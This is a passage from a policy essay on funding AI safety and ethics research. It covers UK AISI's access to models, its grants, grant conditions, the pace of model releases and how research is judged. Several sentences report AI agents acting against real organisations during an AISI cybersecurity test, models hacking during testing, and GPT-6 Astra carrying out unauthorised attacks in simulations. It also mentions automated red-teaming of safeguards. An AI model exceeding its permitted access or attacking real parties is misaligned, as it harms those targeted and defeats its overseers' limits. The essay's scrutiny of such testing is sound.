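AISI depends on companies' goodwill because it has no legal power to demand a model. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to let it test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). The same month, the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. AISI regained access after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri.

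British MPs want to replace voluntary cooperation with legal requirements. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of legal powers over access among ten gaps in Britain's rules. It adds that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when AISI and a company disagree about safety. A law would probably help, but the MPs point out that most of the leading developers are headquartered in the United States or China. Britain could set conditions for selling a model in the country, which is a weaker power than being able to inspect any model at any time.

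Testing also carries risks. In 2026 UK AISI disclosed that AI agents had acted against real people and organisations during a routine cybersecurity test, and it has since tightened its security. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes the institute as saying nobody had told the models to avoid the internet. A university team with fewer engineers could easily make the same mistake.

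### Grants from the institute

UK AISI's first grants went to 20 projects on protecting infrastructure and public systems from AI-related risks, with a maximum of £200,000 each, according to its *Strengthening AI Resilience*. A larger fund followed in 2025. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* describes awards of £50,000 to £1 million, totalling over £27 million for more than 60 projects, an average of roughly £450,000. Grant holders can also receive computing and advice from the institute's researchers, which solves part of the access problem that remains under open academic calls.

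The fund's backers also include Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, and the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* puts OpenAI's contribution at £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. Benkler's objection to the Amazon programme applies more strongly here, because AISI also tests these companies' models. Still, the backers have a good reason to want alignment research that works, whoever does it. An annual list of rejected proposals by subject, without names, would help outsiders judge whether the fund avoids topics its backers dislike.

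Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that AISI should not become a research funder, because its technical staff are its scarcest asset and should do what nobody else can. This makes sense for routine grant administration. But grant holders benefit from advice from people who have tested unreleased models, and UKRI's staff could not provide it. UKRI could handle the applications and contracts while AISI helps choose topics and supervise. AISI says it is unlikely to run a similar fund in 2026 but expects to run other academic grants.

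### Conditions on every AI grant

All the designs so far create a separate fund. Gardner and colleagues instead propose attaching conditions to every AI grant, including those whose applicants have no interest in ethics. Applicants would write a "Trustworthy AI Statement" explaining how they will meet recognised standards, and the funder would review it and monitor the project afterwards. The same rule would apply when public bodies buy AI systems.

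One of their examples shows how such a form might help. American health systems used an algorithm to pick out patients who needed extra care, and it predicted each patient's future costs as a stand-in for illness. Because less money was spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, the algorithm cut the number of Black patients it selected by more than half. Removing cost from the prediction eliminated the bias. A question on the form about whether a system predicts what its makers want to know could have exposed the problem before anyone wrote code. However, the buyer would have had to ask it, since many commercial systems never receive a grant.

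Nobody has tried Gardner and colleagues' full proposal, but the EU's ethics appraisal is close to it. A likely weakness of both is that applicants can copy approved phrases. Gardner and colleagues propose monitoring to address this, and they accept that the statement would not be enough without wider regulation.

To estimate the cost of monitoring, suppose a funder receives 1,000 AI proposals a year and funds 150. If each statement takes an applicant two days to write and a reviewer half a day to read, and each funded project needs two days of checking, the total is 2,800 working days, or £1.4 million at £500 a day. Most of that goes on statements in proposals that are rejected, so asking only shortlisted applicants for statements would remove much of the cost.

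### Grants and the pace of new models

Researchers who study AI models also have to cope with how quickly the models change. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and at least six newer versions (5.1, 5.2, 5.4, 5.5, 5.6 and GPT-6) by the end of September 2026, or about one every ten weeks. At that pace, about 15 versions would come out during a three-year grant and about 20 during a four-year grant.

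Version numbers are a crude measure of AI progress, because companies decide what to call a new model, and nearly two and a half years separated GPT-4 from GPT-5. Measured performance is a better guide. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. If that continued, performance in those areas would grow by a factor of 2^(m/8) over m months, or about 23 over a three-year grant and 64 over a four-year grant. If work started nine months after the proposal, performance would grow by a factor of about 49 between the proposal and the end of a three-year grant.

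These factors apply only to particular tests, so they do not mean that models become 23 times more dangerous. The pace may also vary. In 2026 AISI reported that the length of cybersecurity tasks that models can complete was doubling every few months, faster than before. An applicant cannot know what models will be able to do by the end of the grant.

How much this matters depends on what the researchers promise to deliver. Suppose a team wins three years of funding to study bias in chatbots that screen job applicants. If it promises to measure the bias of one named model, its main paper will describe a product that employers have probably stopped using. If it promises a test that runs on any chatbot, it can repeat the test with every release and learn whether bias is falling. Inspect has lasted since 2024 for this reason, and mathematical results age even more slowly. The cancelled ARIA call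 was especially likely to become outdated, because it would have funded abilities that companies were racing to build.

Shorter grants are one remedy. AISI opened its call for resilience projects in October 2024 and named the winners less than six months later. ARIA has paid for twelve nine-month projects on AI systems that run scientific experiments. But a doctoral student needs three or four years, and a university can't easily hire good people for nine months, so short grants favour teams that already have staff.

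A better compromise is to fund a team for several years and let it change its research question once a year. ARIA did roughly this when it kept its toolkit teams and dropped the funding call around them. A research council and its auditors would have to accept that the final report may not match the original proposal.

Policy work takes longer. The genetic discrimination law took 13 years to go from recommendation to Act, and the AI Act's high-risk duties will apply more than eight years after the expert group published its guidelines. So a group that wants to influence a standard or a law gains more from staying funded than from keeping up with every release.

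### Upkeep, standards work and evaluation

Most grants pay to make something and end once it exists. The table gives estimated costs for funding three neglected jobs, assuming a skilled employee costs £100,000 a year including overheads.

| Job | Assumptions | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Maintaining tools | A quarter of one post for each of 20 tools | £500,000 a year |
| Standards work | One researcher, one day a week for three years | £60,000 |
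| Independent trial | 164 teams at £5,000 each, and two evaluators for two years | About £1.2 million |

Maintenance funding is the easiest to justify, since small firms have already lost at least one useful toolkit because nobody could keep it up to date. Funders should pay for maintenance only where outsiders use the tool, or they will preserve software that nobody wants. Even Inspect needs this support. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think it could become the industry standard, but only with sustained government money.

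Standards work costs little relative to its potential influence, though £60,000 is several times what the EU's StandICT scheme can pay each expert on average. Because outsiders can't see the drafting records, a funder should ask its experts to keep a dated list of the changes they propose.

An independent trial would cost £1.2 million, about 3.5% of RAi UK's budget, and one good trial could save later funders from paying for tools that don't work. The evaluators should report to someone other than the programme's managers, who will need favourable results when they apply for more funding.

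Testing the newest models costs far more. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* reports using over 700,000 hours of computing, measured in time on an older Nvidia chip, to search automatically for ways around one release's safeguards. At an assumed rental price of $1.50 an hour, that would cost about $1 million, close to the largest grant from the Alignment Project. A university cannot match this with an ordinary grant, so it would need donated computing, access to a public supercomputer, or to work with AISI.

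### The dispute over judging research by uptake

Funders have good reasons to count users, and ARIA designs its programmes from the outset so that industry, government or investors can take over the results. The argument against this approach is that it favours work companies already want and are most likely to fund without public money.

Suppose 30 companies adopt a free tool for checking the accuracy of hiring software, but 27 of them would otherwise have bought or built something similar. Another project designs a way for rejected applicants to appeal, and five companies adopt it, none of which would have offered appeals without it. Six times as many companies adopted the accuracy tool, but it changed what only three of them did, while the appeals project changed what five did.

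Judging projects by uptake also discourages critical research before anyone writes a proposal. A researcher who suspects that software for reading emotions in job interviews does not work will struggle to find a vendor willing to be a partner. If the funder scores proposals by their partners, she will lose to someone who plans to improve the software, and nobody will notice that her study is missing.

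A similar pressure could affect a body that depends on companies for access. If ministers judged AISI by how many developers cooperate with it, the institute would have a reason to soften its findings. Its publications show no sign of this. In September 2026, for example, it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models. But outsiders can't see any findings that AISI chose not to publish.

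Supporters of uptake can answer that critical research is sometimes wrong or trivial, and that funders need a way to stop paying for it. A funder could check whether other researchers reproduced the finding, and whether the organisation it criticised had to respond by changing the system, withdrawing it or publishing a defence. Both tests are stricter than influence on public debate, and the study of the interview software could pass them without the vendor's approval.

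The dispute depends on how far companies' wishes and the public interest coincide. They overlap a good deal on security and reliability, since a bank and its customers both want software that resists attack, but much less on discrimination, working conditions or whether to use AI at all. Uptake is therefore a reasonable test for a security tool but not for a whole programme. The simplest way to protect research that companies may not want is to reserve part of the budget for work that needs no industrial partner, much as Congress reserved a share for the ethics of genetics.

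### What Britain and the EU plan to fund

Britain is using several of these designs at once. DSIT expects UKRI to spend £38.6 billion and ARIA £1.2 billion of a £58.5 billion research budget for the four years to 2029–30. The £240 million for AISI is about 0.4% of that budget, though UKRI and ARIA will also pay for some safety-relevant research.

In its February 2026 AI strategy, UKRI plans to spend about £1.6 billion on AI over the same period. It lists responsible and trustworthy AI as a priority alongside developing the technology, using AI in research, training people, helping businesses innovate and building infrastructure. A priority protects funding less than a fixed share does, because managers can move money between priorities. If UKRI copied the genome project's 5%, it would spend about £80 million on responsible and trustworthy AI, more than twice RAi UK's budget.

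In July 2025, the European Commission proposed spending €175 billion on research between 2028 and 2034, nearly double the current programme's budget before adjusting for inflation. Much of the collaborative research would follow the priorities of a new European Competitiveness Fund, and a much smaller part would be research on society. This fits the move away from ethics and towards competitiveness that Warso and Keseru described. The European Parliament and national governments can change the proposal, and the amount for AI ethics would depend on later work programmes.

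Under such a programme, the appraisal of ordinary grants could well be the EU's main tool for AI ethics. If the Commission keeps the appraisal and funds more AI projects, more projects will have to answer the appraisal's ethics questions, even if no call mentions ethics. The Commission would also need more experts, or each proposal would get less attention.
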